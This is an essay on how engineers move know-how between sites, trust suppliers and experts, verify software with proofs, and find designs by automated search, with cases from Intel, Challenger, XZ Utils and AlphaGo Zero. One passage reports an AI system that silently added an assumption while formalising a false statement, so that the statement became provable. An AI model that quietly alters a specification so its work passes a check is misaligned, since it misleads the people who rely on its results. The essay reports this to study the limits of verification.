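Chip-makers often have to move know-how between factories. When Intel moved a new manufacturing process out of its development plant in the 1980s, engineers at the receiving factory would try to improve it, perhaps by choosing newer machines or adjusting the settings to their own preferences. This began to cause trouble as the features on chips shrank below a micrometre. Changes in barometric pressure could affect the result, and in one case the length of an electrode's cooling hose was enough to ruin it. Some factories took months to catch up with the original plant.

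Under Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy, engineers setting up a new factory had to reproduce everything in the old one that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. They compared the two factories at every stage, from the gas flows going into the machines to the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause. They could not adjust another setting to compensate, because that might disrupt something nobody was measuring.

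In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk from Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, the executive who imposed Intel's policy of that name recalls that when his colleagues asked for a vote, he counted 21 people in the room and announced that he had 22 votes. He says that even the paint and floor tiles are the same in every factory, and that the policy drives many of his engineers nuts. Originally, though, the policy covered little beyond what could affect production, and Intel later extended it to almost everything.

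It worked very well by Intel's own figures. Two new factories matched the output of the development plant from the start. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring of the chips, the plants differed so little that engineers had only two possible causes to check, and within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe. Ten differences that might interact would have given them 1,024 combinations to consider.

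This is much like copying all three features of the uncle's bow because one doesn't know which of them matters. It avoids the problem that defeated the laser builders, whose hosts could not tell them what was important. But it takes a lot of cooperation, because engineers have to audit each other's plants and agree on every change. It also needs a working factory to copy, so it can't help build the first one. Intel's engineers did not use it while developing a process, because they had to try things that nobody had done before.

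### A toaster, some chips and a laser made of foil

A few people have tried to make modern products by themselves. The best known is Thomas Thwaites, a London design student who decided in 2009 to build an electric toaster from raw materials. He bought the cheapest toaster he could find, for £3.94, and took it apart. It had about 400 pieces, so he settled for a simplified version made of steel, copper, nickel, mica and plastic.

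He got iron ore from an old mine, but the metal from his home-made furnace broke when he hammered it. Modern metallurgy textbooks are written for readers who have a steelworks, and he found a sixteenth-century one more helpful. He eventually smelted a small lump of iron in a microwave oven, using a method from a patent. He extracted copper from mine water, collected mica in Scotland, and melted down scrap for plastic and Canadian coins for nickel. The toaster took nine months to make and cost him nearly £1,200. When he plugged it into the mains, it ran for about five seconds before the heating element melted.

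Sam Zeloof did much better with a much harder product. In 2018, while still at school in New Jersey, he made a working amplifier chip with six transistors in his parents' garage, and by 2021 he had made a chip with 100. But he started much further along. He bought silicon wafers, and for the later chip they came with some of the most delicate layers already on them. He repaired second-hand laboratory equipment, converted a projector to print the circuit patterns, and studied papers and patents from the decades when companies had made chips on ordinary workbenches. His features were about 10 micrometres across, some twenty times larger than those for which Intel introduced Copy Exactly. Larger features tolerate more imperfections in manufacturing, which is one reason he could manage without copying an existing plant in detail.

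Most of the TEA lasers that hobbyists build at home from published guides are a simpler relative of the one Collins studied, so they don't test his argument as directly as they seem to. The simpler laser uses the nitrogen in ordinary air and works without mirrors. Two metal bars serve as electrodes, and sheets of aluminium foil separated by plastic store the charge. *Scientific American* published plans for an amateur nitrogen laser in 1974, the year of Collins's paper. A few amateurs do build the carbon dioxide kind, which Collins studied.

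| Builder | Books and advice | Bought parts and materials | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thwaites | An old textbook, a patent, a professor of mining | Scrap plastic, nickel coins, a toaster to imitate | Microwave oven, hand tools, mains electricity |
| Zeloof | Textbooks, papers, patents, other hobbyists' videos | Silicon wafers, chemicals | Used laboratory equipment, an adapted projector |
| Laser hobbyists | Guides, videos, online forums | Foil, plastic sheet, metal bars, high-voltage components | An ordinary home workshop |

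The laser guides suggest that much of what people once had to learn by visiting a laboratory can be written down, if the writer has built the laser and wants the reader to succeed. But nobody has interviewed the hobbyists as Collins interviewed the physicists, so we don't know how many followed a guide and failed, or got stuck and asked on a forum.

None of these builders had a factory or colleagues at the next bench, but all of them had learned from other people. Thwaites came closest to working without society's help, and he had by far the most trouble, nearly all of it with materials that the others could buy. His failure is only weak evidence that the job was impossible. He was a designer with no training in metallurgy, he spent nine months on it, and a second attempt often fixes faults like a heating element that melts after five seconds.

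## Why engineers rely on trust, and what checking can replace

Thwaites spent most of his nine months on materials that other people buy. Buying is much quicker, but the buyer has to take somebody's word for what the material is. A European steel mill usually sends structural steel with a certificate listing the batch's chemical composition and the results of a few strength tests. A mill inspector from outside the production department signs it, and for critical jobs the buyer's inspector or an independent one signs too.

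The engineer who designs a beam from this steel seldom sees it tested. She has not repeated the experiments behind the design standard or watched the laboratory burn the fireproofing whose test report is in her files. The person who approves her drawings will probably check some of her calculations and assume the rest are as good.

### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can rationally believe something on an expert's word, without having the evidence for it. Suppose a metallurgist has evidence that a steel won't crack at −20 °C. The beam's designer has no such evidence, but she has good reasons to think that the metallurgist ran the right tests. On Hardwig's view, she can rationally believe that the steel is safe, even if she could not run the tests herself or follow the results. If she insisted on judging everything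 for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper on how often a beam of light produced certain short-lived particles. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 of the events they were looking for. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

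In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he adds that the designer's reasons depend partly on the metallurgist's character. The metallurgist must be honest and careful as well as competent, and recognise the limits of his knowledge.

Hardwig also says that the designer's reasons are evidence only about the metallurgist, not about the steel. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, objects that this makes Hardwig's view incoherent, because the metallurgist also relies on other people's word and so may have no evidence to pass on. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice. If 99% of a mill's certificates have proved accurate, the next one is evidence about the steel in the ordinary sense, and a machine could use it without judging the mill's character.

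The argument is good as a description of human experts, but it rests on human limits. Hardwig's reason for depending on others is that "intellect is too small and life too short", and he grants that a talented person might escape dependence on any *particular* expert. A machine that read faster and lived longer could escape more of it. (It would still have to wait for the fatigue tests.)

### Goodwill and regular habits

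In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, whereas people can rely on almost anything regular. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his punctual habits to tell the time. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting that another person could harm you while not expecting them to.

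By this definition, an engineer may trust the maker of her bolts, or she may merely rely on him because he would lose money if they broke. Baier's shoppers merely rely on a grocer when they count on his concern for profits to keep poison off the shelves. Much of what engineers call trust is probably a mixture of trust and mere reliance, backed by contracts and inspections.

Goodwill is not enough either, because people who trust someone usually leave some decisions to them, and a well-meaning person can still decide badly. Baier imagines a babysitter who paints the nursery purple, thinking it an improvement. Similarly, a steel mill might try to help a customer by sending stronger steel than they ordered. Stronger steels are often harder to weld, and the welder will be using a procedure meant for the weaker one.

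### Three billion hours

One might hope to avoid all this by testing the finished product. For some products that is hopeless, as a short calculation shows.

American and European regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. The figure comes from a rough historical estimate. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so each could happen about once in a billion hours.

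If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a run so long that a worse system would have had less than a 5% chance of surviving it:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3\times 10^{9}\ \text{hours}$$

That is about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, or 541 if one failure occurred.

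Engineers try to get round this by using independent systems and multiplying their failure probabilities. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But suppose 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a shared design mistake. Then both fail together about once in ten million hours, a hundred times too often. Testing for such a rare shared cause would take tens of millions of hours, so the claim that the systems are independent rests largely on judgement.

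The sociologist John Downer concludes in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that aircraft certification as a whole rests on judgement and the record of earlier designs. Manufacturers change airliners slowly, investigators study every crash, and people can trust a new model mainly because it resembles older ones that have flown for many millions of hours. In *Trust and Technology* (2010), Downer adds that regulators often lack the knowledge to assess a design, so they assess the people behind it instead. Many of the people who sign on the regulator's behalf work for the manufacturer.

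This has worked well, since airliners very rarely crash. But it depends on judging correctly which differences matter. Boeing's 737 MAX was a revision of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. Its new software could push the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. Boeing's staff did much of the certification work for the regulator. Two 737 MAXs crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

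Most engineering has easier targets. If one failure in 10,000 hours is acceptable for a pump, running ten pumps for about four months without a failure is enough to show that the design meets the target, at least until the pumps begin to wear out. A machine with no predecessors to learn from could run that test alone. To establish that an airliner was as safe as a modern one, it would have to fly a great many of them for a very long time.

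### Bolts that passed the test

A mechanic who tightens a bolt trusts the marking on its head. Six lines mean the bolt is Grade 8, made of a strong alloy steel. In the 1980s, American fastener makers, and then a committee of Congress, found that importers and dealers were selling large numbers of falsely marked bolts. Many had six lines but were Grade 8.2, made of a cheaper boron steel.

The two grades are equally strong at room temperature, so a buyer's pull test would have measured strength accurately but missed the difference between them. Makers may temper Grade 8.2 at 650 °F instead of 800 °F, and it loses its clamping force sooner in hot places, such as near an engine.

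Sampling has its own difficulty when dealers mix good and bad bolts. If a fraction $f$ of them are bad, the chance that $n$ random samples include no bad ones is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of bolts are bad, a buyer who tests 50 will miss the problem about 60% of the time. The buyer must test about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it, and testing a bolt to its breaking point destroys it.

The Fastener Quality Act of 1990 required accredited laboratories to test samples of many high-strength fasteners, and manufacturers to register their marks so that buyers could trace a bad bolt to its maker. Manufacturers objected that good factories already controlled quality during production, and the government kept postponing the rules. In 1999 Congress narrowed the act and exempted fasteners from factories with recognised quality systems, but kept the penalties for false marking. Congress had intended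 testing to replace trust in manufacturers, but the amended act mainly made it easier to catch those who abused that trust.

### Damage that came to seem normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings failed to seal it, though no counterfeit parts were involved.

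The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had found scorched O-rings after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they investigated, worked out that the seal still had some margin, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on the next flight then seemed normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". She argues that the managers mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. People higher up saw summaries in which their subordinates had already declared the problem acceptable, so they had little reason to look further.

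The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching below 53 °F, the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers questioned their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and damage had occurred on a warm day as well as a cold one. Including the flights without damage would have made it clear that damage was more common in the cold. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, seven had damage, including all four of the coldest. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four would be among those seven was about 1 in 250.

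The earlier successes were also weaker evidence than they seemed. By the same reasoning as for the airliner, 24 flights without a loss give 95% confidence only that the chance of losing a shuttle is below about 12% per flight. Some NASA managers estimated that chance at 1 in 100,000.

NASA redesigned the joint and set up a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. The redesign lasted better than the organisational change. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after managers had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank.

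The *Challenger* accident counts against the idea that more checking would remove the need for trust. People had checked the joints after every flight whose boosters were recovered, and they had the data they needed. A machine working alone would have had no customer to please, but it could have made the same mistake if it had treated each successful flight as proof of a safety margin.

### The helpful stranger

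Many versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. For years one unpaid developer maintained it. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, while other accounts, probably run by the same person or group, complained that the developer was too slow and should accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained permission to publish new versions.

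In February 2024 the attacker published a version with a back door, hiding the harmful code in files that looked like damaged test samples. A script unpacked the code when somebody built the program from the official download, but the script was missing from the public copy of the source code, where reviewers were most likely to look. On some Linux systems, the back door would have let the attacker run commands on any machine that accepted remote logins.

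Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door in March because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. It had reached only a few versions of Linux, mostly test versions, and distributors quickly withdrew it. Some also began to build programs directly from the public source code instead of from the developer's package. This avoids malicious code that appears only in the package, but it doesn't help a tired maintainer working alone tell whether a volunteer is genuine.

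Even reading all the source code would not be enough, as Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Computers run the machine code that a compiler produces, not the source code that people write. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions: one inserted a back door whenever it compiled the login program, and the other inserted both additions whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. An attacker could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, and every later compiler built with the old one would still contain them.

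Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." David A. Wheeler later developed a partial defence. A checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final version with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler and it always produces the same output from the same source, the two should match. The check still assumes that nobody has put the same trick into both compilers, but that is much easier to believe than that one particular compiler is clean.

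### Proofs that need no trust in the prover

A more ambitious way to check software is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the software behaves as it should. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that such proofs would never give people much confidence. They said mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use it, and nobody would do that for thousands of dull pages about a payroll program. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, notes that interest in verification has risen sharply, partly because AI systems now write programs that no person fully understands.

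Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes a nonsensical proof, because a small program called a proof checker will reject it. People no longer need to read the proofs themselves. This is an exception to Hardwig's argument, because someone who can't follow a proof, and has good reason to distrust whoever wrote it, can still find out whether it is valid.

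Formal verification used to take a prohibitive amount of work. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), verifying seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, took experts years. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

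Programmers already tested these libraries by "fuzzing", feeding a program huge numbers of altered or random inputs to see if it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into statements to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could try them all. The work took a few weeks.

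The proofs are about the compiled code, so they also address Thompson's trick, at least in these programs. Claude would have had to reason about any back door that a compiler had put in the machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for verifying compiled programs on the most common type of desktop processor. But someone still has to trust the proof checker and the computer that runs it, and a no-crash theorem would not rule out a back door that never caused a crash.

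### What the proofs leave open

A program that has been proven never to crash can still calculate every bolt torque wrongly. Programmers call such faults logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as violations of the implicit rules that govern how software should work. Somebody has to make a rule explicit before a proof can show that the program follows it.

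The result is called a specification, and it can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, give an example. Researchers asked an AI system to translate into formal language the deliberately false statement that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The system silently added the assumption that $x$ was a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. The checker would be right to accept the proof, but it would be worthless because the original statement is still false.

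AI systems also misdescribe the programs they are supposed to verify. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software. Nearly all the descriptions were grammatical, but they scored only about 46% on matching what the code did. Working from the compiled code, as Anthropic did, avoids that particular mistake.

A good project therefore leaves as little as possible for people to take on trust. When Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the code behind the Signal messaging app, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proof relies on about 26,000 lines describing the processor and what the code should do. Nobody has to trust the 6.5 million lines, and a careful team could read the 26,000 if it knew a good deal about both cryptography and chips.

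Errors do turn up in that smaller part. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues examined three verified systems for sharing work between computers and found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the verification tools, or the code that connected the systems to the outside world. They found none in the parts that the proofs covered.

Hardware can also behave differently from its description. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by reading nearby memory cells so often that electric charge leaked between them. They called the effect Rowhammer. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't apply to a chip with this flaw.

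The software engineer Mary Shaw argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) that people leave much of what they need from a system unsaid, and sometimes don't know it themselves. She describes a chemical company that moved its plant operators into a central control room. The operators then had less control than the company expected, because they could no longer notice trouble by smells and sounds as they walked around the plant. A proof that the control room displayed every reading correctly would not have revealed the problem.

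Shaw also mentions the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The company had validated its program months earlier, but the flaw was in a data file, which it considered less risky.

Proof has replaced a great deal of trust in programmers but hardly any in steel mills, because physical parts have no equivalent of a proof checker. A structural engineer can prove that a beam will hold if the steel has the strength on its certificate, but only a test can show that the steel is that strong, and only for the piece tested. The test also requires an accurate machine. A lone agent could check the machine by comparing several instruments with one another and with known weights, as it could for the torque wrench, so this mainly takes time and equipment.

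### Who signs

When people can't check engineering work any further, they want to know who is responsible for the result. In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, and one of them usually has to seal the drawings for a building or bridge. The seal means that the engineer did the work or was in charge of it. Most states exempt manufacturers' employees from licensing, so the designer of a car's brakes generally doesn't need a licence, and the company is held responsible for the brakes in court.

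The walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City shows what a seal commits an engineer to. Two walkways, one above the other, were to hang from the same long steel rods. The firm that made the steelwork proposed using two sets of shorter rods instead, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers approved the drawings without calculating the effect of the change. In 1981 the walkways fell, killing 114 people.

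Two of the engineers lost their Missouri licences. They argued that the steel firm customarily designed such connections, but in 1988 an appeal court held that they could not hand over the responsibility that came with the seal. They were entitled to rely on others to do the work, but were still answerable for any mistakes in it.

Licensing boards license people, based on their degrees, exams and years of supervised practice. An engineer can still seal a design that a machine produced, provided she was in charge of the design work. Staying in charge becomes difficult if the machine works faster than she can check. She then has to trust the design as Hardwig's layman trusts an expert, even though the law treats her as the expert.

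The machine could account for its work by keeping better records than most engineers and explaining every decision on request. Its owner or an insurer could pay for any damage. Punishment is harder, because taking away a licence deters only someone who minds losing it, though a purchasing system that pays its invoices on time to get better terms might also respond to penalties. In Baier's terms, the machine's customers could rely on it, as shoppers rely on the grocer's interest in his profits, but they would be unwise to trust it.

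That may be enough for much of commerce, which already runs on contracts between companies with no goodwill between them. It is less reassuring when nobody can detect a fault until people are on the walkway. But someone has to be accountable because other people will use what is built, so a machine that built a footbridge only for itself would not need an engineer's seal.

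## Design by search without inherited know-how

Beavers build dams for their own use, so no one has to certify them. In the 1960s the Swedish biologist Lars Wilsson reared young beavers in isolation. When he released them into running water, they built nearly perfect dams at the first attempt, according to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*. So a builder can make a working structure without being taught. Computers have also found working designs without studying how people design such things, though with more human help than is first obvious.

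### Animals that never saw it done

The beavers' skill comes from natural selection, which involves no understanding. Animals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit whatever made the difference. Over enough generations this can produce parts that an engineer would recognise. Young planthoppers of the genus *Issus*, for example, have toothed gears on their hind legs, which make both legs kick at the same moment when the insect jumps.

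The best-controlled evidence about animal builders comes from the oldfield mouse, an American species. Its burrow has a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber, and an escape tunnel that rises towards the surface but stops short of it. Hoekstra and Robinson (2022), in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, report that mice born in a laboratory dig this burrow even if they have never seen one or touched soil. They also dig it when raised by deer mice, a related species that digs a short, simple burrow. They can start at 19 days old, before weaning.

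Beavers may have little idea what a dam is for. When Wilsson played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker on a concrete floor, they built over the dry floor. They also covered the loudspeaker while ignoring a visible leak through a clear, silent pipe. Żurowski (1992), in *Building activity of beavers*, doubts that sound is the main trigger in the wild. He recorded 27 dams at 17 sites in Poland, and he could hear the water at only one site before the beavers built. He thinks they build mainly for safety.

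Not all animal building is innate. Gallo and Chittka (2018), in *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?*, describe an experiment in which researchers reared honeybees in round plastic cells. The bees later built hexagonal cells without having seen any, but the sizes varied a lot and the bases were irregular. Young bees that had access to normal comb or to experienced workers built normal comb. Chimpanzees seem to depend on learning much more. In the wild they learn young to build nests to sleep in, but *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in U.S. Zoos, Sanctuaries, and Research Facilities* found that keepers had seen only 29.5% of immature captive chimpanzees do it, when at least 90% were old enough. (Zoos differ from forests in other ways too, so lack of teaching may not be the whole explanation.)

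A beaver reared alone shows that a builder can do without *social* learning, but it did not work out how to build a dam by itself. It inherited know-how in its genes, because earlier beavers lived or died partly by how well they built. Natural selection did start without any know-how. It isn't an agent, and the necessity claim is about agents, but this is not a good defence of the claim because engineers have been giving the same process to machines for decades.

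### A circuit that nobody designed

An *evolutionary algorithm* is a computer program that starts with a batch of random designs and scores each one. It keeps the best, makes a new batch by combining and slightly altering them, and repeats this many times.

Most such programs test their designs in simulation, but Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested his on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple cells that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He wanted a circuit that would output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. This would have been trivial with a clock, but he didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones take at least a tenth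 of a millisecond to repeat, and many people thought the task impossible.

Each batch contained 50 circuits. A circuit heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score was

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{1\ \text{kHz}} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{10\ \text{kHz}} i_t\right|$$

where $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$. The more the output differed between the two tones, the higher the score. Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that merely passed the input through to the output would score zero.

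No circuit in the first batch could do the task. After 220 generations the best one was basically copying its input. By generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson says the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer. The last unwanted spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100, and he stopped at 5,000. The run took about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or roughly two weeks, during which he worked on something else.

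The final circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Human designers avoid such effects because they are hard to calculate. They divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can understand it.

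But the circuit worked only in conditions like those it had evolved in. It made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded it into another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution there made it perfect again. He proposed testing every design on about ten chips at different temperatures. Engineers' conventions may have ruled out some circuits that use very few components, but they also make a design more likely to work on another chip.

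Thompson supplied the goal, the test equipment and a chip whose makers had ensured that no configuration could damage it. He also had to find a good way to score configurations. His earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1, failed.

### An antenna shaped like a bent paper clip

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed an antenna for three small satellites. The antenna had to fit into a cylinder about 15 cm wide and high, weigh less than 165 grams, and work over a wide range of angles at two frequencies. A contractor designed one by conventional methods, while a separate team tried using an evolutionary algorithm.

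In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) describe each design as a small program for bending wire. One command added a straight piece of a given length, and others changed the direction of the next piece. The NEC4 simulator calculated how well the antenna would perform. The team evaluated each design several times, with small random errors in the angles and the thickness of the wire, and kept the worst score. This favoured antennas that would still work if built slightly wrong, a kind of protection that Thompson's circuit lacked.

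The first winning antenna met all the requirements, but NASA changed the launch vehicle, which put the satellites in a much lower orbit. The satellites now needed some signal straight up, where the antenna had none because its four arms were identical. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the team switched to a single arm, banned branches because they were hard to make accurately, and rewrote the scoring. They had a new prototype within a month. It looks like a bent paper clip, and in March 2006 it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

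On a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient and a pair of the contractor's was 38% efficient. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's. These comparisons are a little unfair to the contractor, who had aimed for a somewhat different pattern of coverage with the mission managers' consent. The three months can hardly include writing the software. According to NASA's announcement, carried by SpaceNews, its scientists spent two years on that, and the first search then took about ten hours on 120 personal computers.

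People also decided what kind of antenna the program would search for. The team chose the four-armed form "from past experience". When the orbit changed, the team recognised that no antenna of that form would work, while the program could only have kept improving four-armed antennas.

### Learning Go without human games

In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the world's best players at the board game Go. DeepMind had first trained it on millions of moves by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

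AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who would win. Before each move, a search looked ahead along the suggested lines of play and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its suggestions were closer to the moves the search had chosen and its estimates were closer to the actual result, which gave the next search better suggestions to start from. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that play began with random moves and passed the human level in a couple of days, after about five million games. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play that many. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier version that had defeated a champion by 100 games to none.

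Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. This is strong evidence against the idea that expertise built up over centuries can be acquired only from people who have it. But Go is unusually convenient for this method because its rules describe the game completely, so a computer can play it millions of times without ever being wrong about what a move does. No set of rules describes a pump that completely, since its bearings, for example, may corrode.

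The method has therefore spread most easily to engineering tasks where a computer can check solutions quickly. In 2023 DeepMind treated writing short sorting routines as a game in which each move adds one instruction. Its program AlphaDev found shorter routines than people had written, and these were added to a widely used C++ library.

### A computer laid out in a week

Circuit-board layout is closer to ordinary engineering. A designer starts from a schematic, which specifies the components and how they connect, then decides where to place each component and how to route each copper track. Tracks that are too long or too close together can spoil the signals.

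The American company Quilter sells a system that lays out circuit boards by reinforcement learning, learning from the results of its own attempts. Quilter says it trains the system on physics and manufacturing constraints, "not human examples". In 2025 it used the system to lay out a small Linux computer with 843 components on two boards. According to the company's announcement in the trade publication I-Connect007, professional designers had quoted 428 hours for the job. The system ran for 27 hours, and one engineer then spent 38.5 hours cleaning up the result. The computer worked the first time it was switched on.

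There is little independent evidence. The trade publications All About Circuits and Electronics Lab give much the same account, and Electronics Lab cites the project itself as the source for the gains. *AI Autonomously Designs a Working Computer*, a blog post by the board manufacturer AtlasPCBEngineering, quotes an *EE Journal* writer confirming that the computer starts up and runs a browser. Quilter has also published the starting files, the raw layout and the final version (*Design Files*), so other engineers can see how much the clean-up changed. There is little reason to doubt that the computer works. The time saved is less certain, because the 428 hours were a quoted estimate and nobody did the job by hand for comparison.

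Even if the system never saw a human layout, it had a good deal of human know-how to work with. Somebody drew the schematic around an existing processor and set the constraints. A rule about how close together two tracks may be is a factory's experience in the form of a number. (In September 2026 Quilter also appointed the author of a well-known textbook on signal quality as its first technical fellow.)

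### What it costs to start from nothing

Suppose a design has twenty parameters, such as lengths and thicknesses, and each has ten possible settings. That makes $10^{20}$ designs. If a simulator takes a microsecond to test one, testing them all takes

$$10^{20}\times 10^{-6}\ \text{s} = 10^{14}\ \text{s} \approx 3\ \text{million years}$$

Now suppose a handbook gives reliable values for twelve of the parameters. Only $10^8$ designs remain, and the same simulator can test them in 100 seconds. Without a simulator, if each test requires building the design and running it for a day, testing them all would take about 274,000 years. The handbook and the simulator both greatly shorten the search, and both usually come from other people.

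No sensible engineer would test every combination. If the twenty parameters didn't affect one another, a machine could adjust them one at a time and finish in 200 tests, or under seven months at one a day. Real parts do affect one another, so the number is usually higher, but guided search still needs to test only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Thompson's 1,800 bits allow about $10^{542}$ configurations, and he needed 250,000 tests. One version of the antenna search described an arm with twelve numbers and stopped after at most 100 generations of 50 designs, or 5,000 trials. Even ten settings for each number would have allowed a trillion designs.

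Guided search works when a slightly better design gets a slightly better score. Thompson's first scoring method gave no credit for small improvements, so the scores couldn't guide the search. Some engineering problems naturally have the same difficulty. A gas laser emits no light until nearly everything is right, although its builder can watch whether the discharge is even. Pumps are easier to improve gradually because a bad pump still moves some water.

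Even a well-guided search takes a long time when each test is slow. At one test a day, 250,000 tests would take 684 years. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would finish in 250 days, but somebody would have to build them. A machine that understood why a design had failed could skip many of the tests, but none of these search programs had that understanding.

### What people still supplied

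| Case | Goal | Means of testing | Parts and fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver dam | No person set one | Survival of earlier beavers | Wood and mud, which the beaver gathers and assembles |
| Thompson's circuit | Thompson's task and scoring | A real chip, tone generator and voltage meter | A finished commercial chip |
| NASA's antenna | Mission requirements | A simulator, then a test chamber | Wire, which people bent and soldered |
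| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | The same rules, run on a computer | Computers, but nothing to build |
| Quilter's boards | A schematic and constraints | The company's model of the physics | Bought components and a factory |

People supplied something to each of the four computer systems, so none was strictly non-social in origin. But the systems show that a machine can do without one important inheritance, knowledge of how people usually solve the problem. In Thompson's circuit and AlphaGo Zero, search replaced that knowledge almost completely.

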